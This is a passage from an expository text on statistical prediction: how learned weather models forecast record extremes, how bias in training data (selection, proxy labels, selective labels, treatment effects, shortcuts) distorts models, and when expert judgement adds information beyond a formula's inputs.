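If a day reaches 37 °C where the old record was 35 °C, the physics forecast is right on average, with a typical error of 2.0 °C. The shrunken forecast averages 34.6 °C, below the old record, and its typical error is 2.9 °C. Each further degree of heat adds 0.2 °C to the shortfall. The shrunken forecast is therefore more accurate across all days together but less accurate on record days, and its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for the networks. Yet the shrunken forecast contains the same information as the physics forecast, and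 extrapolation does not cause its shortfall.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar effect within physics-based forecasting. The European Centre also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. For record-breaking events, HRES had a much smaller error than the ensemble average. Both come from the same physical equations, so an inability to extrapolate can't explain the difference.

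### Comparing probabilities

Their remedy is to compare forecasts that give probabilities. If 15 of an ensemble's 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is roughly 30%. Learned models can produce ensembles too, provided that their training does not push every member towards the average. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, the network behind Google's WeatherNext 2. They trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, which for an ensemble forecast and an outcome $y$ is

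$$E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, and lower scores are better. The score improves when ensemble members are close to the outcome (the first term) and when they differ from each other (the second term). Suppose the temperature will be either 30 or 40 °C with equal probability. An ensemble with every member at 35 °C scores 5, while one with half its members at each value scores 2.5. Training with this loss therefore favors forecasts that keep the extreme possibilities.

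Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of an earlier DeepMind model called GenCast, against the physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They again set the record thresholds from ERA5 for 1979–2017. Their main measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared loss for forecasts of the probability of a yes/no event. They fixed the thresholds in advance and scored every day, so false alarms counted and the forecaster's dilemma did not arise.

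In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records that occurred were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen.

But weather services usually correct a raw ensemble statistically before issuing it, so Wessel and colleagues also fitted a simple correction to the physics ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. For each location and lead time, the correction adjusted the centre and width of a bell curve. It reduced the share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Most of the raw ensemble's misses therefore came from errors that a correction fitted to two years of past forecasts could remove.

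The corrected ensemble's miss rate is low partly because it overpredicts records, and miss rates don't count false alarms. In forecasts three days ahead, only 72 records occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the raw ensemble. The correction improved the physics ensemble's Brier score, which penalises false alarms, by only 14%. WeatherNext 2 still leads the corrected ensemble, but by much less than the raw miss rates suggest.

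### Were the records new to the models?

An event that breaks the 1979–2017 record tests a model's ability to extrapolate only if the event was not in the model's training data. That is true of some of the models in the dispute, but not all.

| Model | Test year | Training data | Test year outside the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2018 | 1979–2017 | Yes |
| GraphCast | 2020 | 1979–2019 | Yes |
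| Pangu-Weather and Fuxi | 2020 | 1979–2017 | Yes |
| Operational GraphCast | 2020 | ERA5, then tuning on 2016–2021 | No |
| WeatherGen | 2022 | ERA5, then tuning on 2016–2021 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2 | 2022 | ERA5, then tuning on later analyses | Not established |

The uncertainty about WeatherNext 2 is serious because it did best in the comparison. Alet and colleagues used 2022 data to make choices while developing FGN, then trained the final version on data up to and including 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google describes WeatherNext 2 as an operational version derived from FGN, and its model page lists the training datasets without giving their years. The 2022 forecasts may have come from a version with an earlier cut-off, but these documents don't establish that. Until Google gives the dates, the WeatherNext 2 result can't count as evidence of extrapolation.

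The evidence for WeatherGen is stronger because, as Alet and colleagues explain, each year's public forecasts come from a version tuned only on data from earlier years. But some of its 2022 "records" may have been lower than temperatures in its tuning data for 2018–2021.

Some of the records counted by Wessel and colleagues probably reflect a difference between datasets more than unusual heat. They took the old records from ERA5 but the 2022 temperatures from the European Centre's operational analyses, which have a finer grid and differ from ERA5 especially over mountains. Of the 795,818 record-breaking cases in the operational analyses, only 317,268, about 40%, were also records in ERA5. A network tuned on operational analyses can learn the difference between the two datasets.

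The choice of dataset also changed the ranking. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score on records than both learned models three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days. Wessel and colleagues therefore used measurements from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. At those two lead times, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score by 10% and 19%, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. Both learned models missed 50–52% of station records, while the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. The station results are the best support for their claim, although the advantage is smaller than in the main comparison. They still cover only temperature in one year, and temperature varies more smoothly than wind or rain.

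### How much does the choice of loss explain?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, operational GraphCast did worse than HRES on the record-breaking events of 2020, even though its tuning data included that year. Extrapolation therefore can't be the whole reason it did worse, although the model may have learned little about those events from a short period of tuning.

HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, which is harder to explain by averaging alone. In the calculation above, less accurate forecasts need more shrinking, so the loss on records should grow with lead time. On the 37 °C day, the shrunken forecast has a typical error of 1.2 °C if the physics forecast's typical error is 1 °C, and 6.3 °C if it is 4 °C. Part of the explanation may be that the networks are relatively better at long-range forecasting, which would offset the greater shrinking.

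The check that selected cases by their forecasts also poses a problem for the reply. For any given value of $X$, the shrunken forecast has the smallest expected squared error, so it should do better when cases are selected only by their forecasts, but HRES did better. HRES may have had information about these cases that GraphCast lacked, but that would be a real advantage of the physics model.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how informative a forecast is from how much it understates extremes. For each location, they replaced every forecast with the distribution of temperatures that had followed forecasts of that value. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not be given a lower distribution. A model that always forecasts 34 °C before a 37 °C day would lose nothing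 under this method, because the correction would replace its 34 °C with the temperatures that actually followed. After the correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on records set in 2020 for every variable and lead time they considered.

This method measures how good a forecast could be after an ideal correction. Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so it already included the outcomes of the record days, which a forecaster working in advance would not have. A correction of this kind can't assign any probability to temperatures above the highest one it was fitted to. Because the fit included the record days, the method tests only part of the extrapolation problem.

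They also report a parallel study of 2022 in which HRES and three learned models, including GraphCast, all started from the same analyses. HRES was still best at short lead times after the correction, but not consistently at longer ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that training on squared error is a large part of why the networks did worse on records, and that HRES also had some real advantage in the first few days.

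### Weather new to a place and weather new to the model

The records in these studies are local. A June temperature that breaks the record in a Siberian valley may be ordinary a thousand kilometres further south, so a network that applies the same parameters across the globe may have been trained on many examples of it. Predicting a local record is therefore a much weaker test of extrapolation than predicting a value more extreme than any in the training data.

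For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts weather, with and without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. They then tested them on storms of category 5, the highest. The versions did about equally well on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the network could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

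The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast forecast it well. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that networks can handle a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. One network's forecast of one storm is weak evidence, but it suggests that learned models are better at forecasting familiar weather in a new place than at forecasting an intensity that appears nowhere in their training data.

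Newer networks trained to forecast probabilities still have trouble with cyclone intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested each model on years after its training period. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave a higher probability than the physics ensemble to the places where the storm went. They mention another benchmark in which a physics ensemble beat the learned ones on storm tracks, so the result may depend on the models and seasons. Both FGN and operational GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble came closer.

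The conditional mean does not readily explain these weak winds. The networks were trained to forecast a range of outcomes, and Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so the averaging did not lower the peaks. The networks may be failing to extrapolate, or they may have learned the weak winds from ERA5, which has weaker cyclone winds than the operational analyses. The learned models' winds stayed close to those in ERA5 even after tuning on the operational analyses. If ERA5 is the cause, the networks are reproducing an error in their training data, and better extrapolation would not remove it.

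## How does bias in the training data enter a model?

Part of a model's error in use, called the data gap, comes from its training records. The recorded values may be wrong, as they are if ERA5's cyclone winds are too weak. Accurate records can also produce a gap, depending on who is in the data, what the label measures, whose outcomes anyone could observe, how people treated the cases, and which features happened to accompany the label.

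### Who is in the data

People who answer a survey may differ from people who don't, and this does the most damage when the difference concerns the survey question itself. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error in an average. Take a population of $N$ people. Person $j$ has a value $G_j$, for instance 1 for supporting a candidate and 0 otherwise, and $R_j$ is 1 if the data include that person and 0 if they don't. If the data include $n$ people, a share $f = n/N$ of the population, then

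$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the average in the data minus the average in the population. On the right, $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $G$ across the whole population, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$.

The derivation starts from the average in the data, which is the population average of $R_j G_j$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. The covariance is $\rho\sigma$ times the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ because $R$ is always 0 or 1. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds however people came to be in the data, if the recorded values are true.

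From a survey around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated the correlation $\rho$ at about $-0.005$ for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. He then considered a hypothetical survey answered by 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If half of all voters support Trump, the error is $-0.005 \times 9.95 \times 0.5$, so the survey puts his support about 2.5 percentage points too low. Slight reluctance among Trump's supporters is enough to produce this correlation, for example if 0.95% of them answer and 1.05% of everyone else does. The 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people, which also has a typical error of 2.5 points. Yet the usual formula would give the larger survey a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

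Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce the error. If the response rates on the two sides double to 1.9% and 2.1%, the survey still shows Trump at 47.5%. The square-root factor falls from about 10 to 7, but the size of $\rho$ grows from 0.005 to about 0.007 and cancels the gain. The answers alone also aren't enough to estimate $\rho$, because $R$ is 1 for everyone who responded. Meng could estimate it only because the true result was known after the election.

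A model's prediction for one kind of patient is also an average over similar patients, so the formula applies within each group of patients with the same features. Suppose a hospital has few patients over 90, but they are typical of their age. The correlation within that age group is then zero, and the hospital's only problem is too few examples. Suppose instead that patients of every age are missing from the records if they deteriorate at another hospital. The correlation is then negative in every age group, the predictions are too low, and giving some ages more weight will not raise them.

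A small random sample can expose this bias if everyone in it is followed up. If a nurse traces 400 randomly chosen patients by phone, the hospital can estimate their rate of deterioration to within about two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a true rate of 16% from the 10% estimated from 60,000 incomplete records. Meng likewise argues that small, high-quality sources deserve far more weight than their size alone would justify.

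Data can also come from too few places. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a neural network trained on more than three million images from 18 studies across the United States to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. Distance, angle, background and the other species present vary between sites, so the relevant sample size for predicting the network's accuracy at a new site is arguably closer to 18 studies than to three million images.

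The 36% is the worst result, and several causes may have contributed to the fall, including backgrounds that the network had learned to associate with particular animals. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray nevertheless conclude that most current measures of whether a model will transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of examples, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They recommend that, before relying on a model, users test it on labelled images from the place where they will use it.

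### What the label measures

A hospital could record every patient and still train a misleading model if the model's label measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their health costs in the next. Cost was a proxy label for illness, which seems reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more.

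Researchers can rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs and outputs together with what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

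Black patients were more ill on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure the need for care. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The averages for the whole sample suggest why. Black patients cost 12% more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one, and a score that accurately predicted cost reproduced this difference.

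Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side of that cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate their illness, in which case the true gap is larger than the reported one. Laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also suggest that Black patients were sicker. Their average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 6.4%, compared with 5.9% in White patients.

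The way to fix a bad proxy is to choose a better label. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The bias did not come from a shortage of data, and adding more patients would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost.

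Adding features can even worsen the bias. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are sicker than average but visit less often. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost, but it would also move these patients further down the list for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of features affects which patients a model identifies for the same type of programme.

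### Whose outcome anyone could observe

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this situation, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have labels.

The harm is greatest when the decision-maker acted on something that nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half of them have a relative in the courtroom who will help them return, and 10% of this half would fail to return if released, compared with 40% of the other half. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the 500 defendants who have one there. The failure rate in the data is then 10%, and a model trained on them predicts 10% for all 1,000. If the court followed the model and released everyone, 250 defendants,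 or 25%, would fail to return. Testing the model on held-out data would not reveal the error, because those data also cover only people the judge released. Adding ten more years of the same judge's decisions would not correct it either, because the failure rate among those released would still be 10%.

This also makes it hard to find out whether a model decides better than a judge. If the model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which avoids these cases by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It works as follows, with invented numbers:

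1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. Suppose she handles 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to return.
2. Rank the 900 by the model's predicted risk. All of them have known outcomes.
3. Choose a stricter judge for comparison, who releases 800 out of 1,000. Move the 100 riskiest people in the model's ranking from "released" to "jailed", which contracts the released group to 800.
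4. Count the failures among the remaining 800. If 50 of the 100 had failed to return, 130 failures remain.
5. Compare this with the stricter judge's own record. If 150 of his 800 failed to return, the model chose the additional people to jail better than he did.

The comparison is fair only if both judges saw similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases at random. Each judge's caseload then contains about the same share of people with relatives in the courtroom, whether or not the relatives' presence was recorded. Contraction can't assess any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, and if she handled few cases, the result may be due to chance.

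Another limitation is that contraction tests the model only as an addition to the lenient judge's decisions, because the 100 people she jailed stay in jail throughout the calculation. She may have jailed exactly the people whose danger doesn't show in the records. If the model working alone would have released many of them, its true failure rate could be higher than the calculated one. This limitation matters beyond the toy example because the best-known comparison of judges with a bail model relies on the same differences in leniency.

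Contraction evaluates a model but does not improve its training data. Improving the data requires observing outcomes that earlier decisions would have prevented. A bank can do this by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting the losses as the price of the information, but few courts would release defendants at random.

Without such experiments, corrections are only partial. A common approach to sample selection is to give more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard methods of this type often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to give more weight to. The paper suggests that where experts almost always agree on a kind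 of case, their shared decision can stand in for the missing outcome. But if the experts all make the same mistake, the model will learn that mistake.

### How people treated the case

In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods learned explicit rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that this rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

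The model had learned the risk of death given a patient's features and the usual treatment, but deciding whom to send home required the risk of death at home. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, which is close to the real figure. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk for asthmatics and recommend sending them home, even though their risk there is 20%.

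If the hospital keeps sending asthmatics to intensive care and only wants to forecast next month's deaths, the 5% prediction is right. It becomes wrong when the hospital uses it to change the treatment that made it accurate.

On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the much simpler logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the negative weight was easy to see and change. Caruana and colleagues write that the researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma too, but rejected it because they could not tell what similar patterns it contained, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive care. The network very plausibly had learned the asthma pattern, but this is an inference from the simpler models. People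 noticed the danger in time and no hospital ever acted on the rule, so the case does not demonstrate actual harm.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to one of the same datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a more opaque method. It also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

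A doctor can remove the asthma term from such a model or redraw it by hand. This is safer than deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model, which could then learn some of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease. But without the term, the model predicts the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise similar patients, even though asthmatics have a higher risk without treatment. The records contain too few asthmatics who went without aggressive care to estimate that higher risk. Adding another 14,000 patients from hospitals with the same policy would only make the estimate of the misleading pattern more precise. Correcting the model requires medical knowledge or data on comparable patients who received different treatment.

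Treatment policies also differ between hospitals, so such a pattern may not hold elsewhere. The asthma rule, for example, would be wrong even as a forecast in a hospital that sends asthmatic pneumonia patients to an ordinary ward. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) distinguish causes of failure that the researcher controls from those inherent in how clinical care produces data, and they place site-specific practices in the second group.

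### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. The chest drains that the collapsed-lung detector relied on are an example. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training detectors for the disease had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took these from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Anything that differed between the two sources then predicted the disease.

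In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data of this kind. The networks did extremely well on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers examined which parts of an image affected the output and found that the networks responded to features such as text markers and the patient's position, as well as to the lungs.

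A marker on an image can outweigh the evidence from the lungs. Suppose half the training images show COVID-19, and a certain marker appears on 90% of these but on only 10% of the others. The marker then multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Suppose also that a patient has fairly clear lungs, which by themselves divide the odds by three, giving a 25% probability of disease. If the image carries the marker, a model that combines both pieces of evidence correctly arrives at odds of three to one, or 75%, which is right for the training data. At a new hospital that puts the same marker on every image, the marker gives no information about disease, so the right answer is still 25%.

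The model in this example has made no statistical mistake, so more images from the same two sources would only reinforce its use of the marker. The developer needs a set of images in which the marker doesn't predict the disease, and the most direct way to get one is to collect images of both infected and uninfected patients from every hospital and every machine. Developers can also crop out a marker they have noticed, but this doesn't remove shortcuts they have overlooked.

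Testing a model at another hospital will catch a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts may work in several hospitals. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognises portable X-rays will seem to recognise disease at all of those hospitals. But it will miss patients who walk in with early disease, who may be the ones a detector would help most.

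More recent work shows that choosing the model with the best average score does not protect against mistaken correlations of this kind. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the MIT researchers who studied the problem, as saying that even with large amounts of training data, the model that is best on average can be the worst for 6 to 75% of cases in a new setting. That range is too wide for a particular hospital to know what to expect, but it suggests that a shortcut can give a model the best average score in one setting and make it the worst choice for many patients in another.

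### Can a model be less biased than the people it learned from?

Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them, if those people were inconsistent enough. Inconsistent people occasionally give a chance to someone their bias would normally exclude, which works like an accidental experiment.

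In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate passes with probability $p_1$ and the weaker with the lower probability $p_0$. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but random influences such as mood or the weather lead him to choose the stronger one in a share $q$ of cases, where $q$ is at most one half. The data record a 1 for each candidate who gets an offer and a 0 for everyone else, including those who never had an interview. The stronger type therefore has an average label of $q p_1$, and the weaker type $(1-q) p_0$. An algorithm that picks the type with the higher average will choose the stronger candidate if

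$$q p_1 > (1-q)\, p_0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Suppose the stronger candidate passes 60% of the time and the weaker 30%. The algorithm then learns to pick the stronger candidate only if the recruiter does so more than a third of the time ($q > 1/3$). If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate 40% of the time, the average label is 0.24 for the stronger type and 0.18 for the weaker. The algorithm always picks the stronger type, and 60% of its choices pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only 20% of the time, the averages are 0.12 and 0.24. The algorithm then always picks the weaker type, and 30% of its choices pass, compared with 36% of the recruiter's. It does worse because it never picks the stronger candidate, whereas the recruiter is inconsistent and sometimes does.

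The threshold in this example exists partly because the data don't record who was interviewed. If they did, the algorithm could compare pass rates among interviewed candidates only, 60% against 30%. Even a little inconsistency would then be enough, given sufficient data. Recording past decisions as well as outcomes is therefore an easy way to improve data that will be used to train a model.

Cowgill tested the argument in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews, and in randomly chosen cases the algorithm could overrule the human screeners. Applicants whom only the algorithm picked were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those whom both picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations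 more productive. The algorithm chose more women, members of racial minorities, applicants without referrals and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

The pattern within these results supports Cowgill's explanation better than the overall gain does. The benefits were greatest for applicants whom screeners rarely selected but judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts. However, the experiment covers one type of job at one company, and the algorithm was trained on verdicts by the company's own interviewers. In Cowgill's theory, enough noise can overcome even bias in how people grade outcomes, but he calls the requirements for completely removing bias extreme and expects such algorithms to reduce it instead.

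The inconsistency must also be unrelated to the outcome. If a recruiter occasionally interviews someone from an unknown college because of an impressive conversation that nobody recorded, those applicants are better than others with the same résumé. The algorithm's predictions for the others will be too high, which is the same error as in the example of the judge who noticed relatives in the courtroom. A developer may be unable to tell from the data alone whether the recruiter acted on a whim or had a good reason.

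Inconsistent decisions help most with selective labels, because they produce outcomes that a consistent decision-maker would never have seen. They could also have helped in the pneumonia case if some doctors had sent asthmatic patients home for no particular reason, though that would be an unacceptable way to collect data. They do little to correct a proxy label. If a health system spends less on average on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, cost will understate Black patients' illness, however erratic the spending is.

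## What can an expert know that a model's inputs leave out?

The judge who noticed relatives in the courtroom and the recruiter who remembered an impressive conversation both acted on facts missing from the data. Unmeasured context is information like this, which is relevant to the outcome but absent from a model's features. People often argue for keeping experts such as nurses and doctors in charge because they can supply this context. The experts must have the missing facts to do so, but some experts have useful information and still predict worse than a formula that lacks it.

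### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and returned to it in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has a formula that uses features such as age and academic specialty to estimate a 0.90 probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would abandon that estimate.

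The formula has no term for broken legs because none of the sociologist's 750 cases had one. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg at any given time, a sample of 750 has a 47% chance of including nobody with a broken leg, and one or two such cases would be far too few to estimate a weight. The doctor doesn't need an estimate from this sample, because everyone knows that a badly injured person goes out less.

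Meehl accepted that an expert should overrule the formula here, but he explained why the case is easy. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, the injury limits movement in practically everybody, and the prediction doesn't rest on a disputed theory. A psychologist who overrules a formula after sensing hidden hostility in an interview has none of these advantages. Meehl thought real clinical cases were seldom as clear as a broken leg, and he advised clinicians to overrule a formula very rarely when a case was less clear.

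### Why facts are missing

A model's inputs often leave out a fact because nobody recorded it. Doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to estimate the risk to patients with bleeding in the gut. The score doesn't account for whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make such bleeding worse. As Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, the patient's electronic record may not list them either, for example if the patient has had little contact with the health system. An emergency physician can ask the patient about these drugs.

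Other facts are recorded in a form the model can't use. A model that takes only numbers and yes/no answers can't use a doctor's written note, although language models can now process some of this material. A third kind, like the broken leg, is too rare for the model to have learned a weight for it, even if the model has an input for it.

These gaps need different remedies. A hospital can add a question about blood thinners to its admission form and retrain the model a year later. It can also hire people to code old notes. For a fact that comes up once in several thousand visits, it may have to rely on someone who understands what the fact implies.

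### What a missing fact is worth

Let $Z$ stand for the unmeasured context. Among patients with the same features $X$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, Z) \,\big|\, X\big]}_{\text{remains once } Z \text{ is known}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X, Z] \,\big|\, X\big)}_{\text{what knowing } Z \text{ is worth}}$$

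The derivation is the same as for the error formula in the first section, except that it splits $Y - E[Y \mid X]$ at $E[Y \mid X, Z]$. The second part measures how far the average outcomes for different values of $Z$ lie from the overall average among patients with the same $X$. If these patients deteriorate equally often whatever their value of $Z$, this part is zero, and knowing $Z$ does not improve the prediction, however striking $Z$ looks at the bedside.

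Suppose that 10% of the emergency department's patients with a certain record deteriorate, so the variance is $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$. But 5% of them look grey and are sweating, which nobody records, and 80% of these deteriorate. The rate among the rest must then be $(0.10 - 0.05 \times 0.80)/0.95$, or about 6.3%. Knowing how the patients look is worth

$$0.05 \times (0.80 - 0.10)^2 + 0.95 \times (0.063 - 0.10)^2 \approx 0.0258$$

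which is about 29% of the variance. Nearly all of this comes from the few grey patients. For the other 95%, the prediction only moves from 10% to 6.3%.

The 29% figure assumes someone who always recognises a grey patient. Suppose a busy nurse notices 60% of the grey patients and mistakenly marks 5% of the others as grey, and that her errors are unrelated to the outcome. About 35% of the patients she marks will deteriorate, compared with 8% of those she doesn't mark, and her marks remove only about 6% of the variance. Most of the value is lost because there are so many healthy-looking patients that mistakenly marking even 5% of them produces more false marks than true ones.

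The average reduction in variance is an especially poor measure of how much a rare fact like a broken leg matters. If a model gives every professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but one in 1,000 has a broken leg and certainly won't go, knowing which professors are injured removes less than 1% of the variance in cinema visits. A developer choosing features by their average benefit would leave this one out, even though it changes the prediction for an injured professor from 90% to zero.

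### Having information and using it well

Alur and colleagues use a small model to show how an expert can have extra information and still predict badly. The outcome is $Y = X + U + \text{noise}$. The algorithm has access only to $X$ and predicts $X$, while the expert sees both $X$ and $U$. The expert's crude rule adds a point for each of the two that is positive, subtracts a point for each that is negative, and varies a little with the expert's mood. For some distributions of $X$ and $U$, the algorithm is much more accurate, even after the best possible rescaling of the expert's predictions. Yet the expert's predictions contain information about $U$ that the algorithm cannot obtain.

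*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. They rated each slide on nine characteristics and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides that their overall ratings failed to capture.

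Interviews don't always improve predictions, even though they offer the best chance to learn what a file omits. In a study from Meehl's book, excerpted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk predicted the same grades using a formula with two inputs, high school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both inputs, plus an interview, further tests and an eight-page form filled in by the student. Their predictions correlated with grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit from the interview.

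Dawes and colleagues report that none of the ratings by parole interviewers in Pennsylvania had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes after a year. A formula using the type of offence, past convictions and violations of prison rules, all of which the interviewers also knew, had a correlation of 0.22. However, the comparison suffers from selective labels, because it covers only the roughly 85% of cases in which the board granted parole, mostly on the interviewer's recommendation.

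When experts win such a comparison, the result is also hard to interpret. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a critical care physician who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a standard scoring system for intensive care. The physician may have combined the facts better, or may only have had more of them. APACHE-III, a later version with different inputs and weights, outperformed such judgements about which patients would survive to leave hospital, so a revised formula could overcome the physicians' advantage, whatever it was.

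### Testing for information with matched pairs

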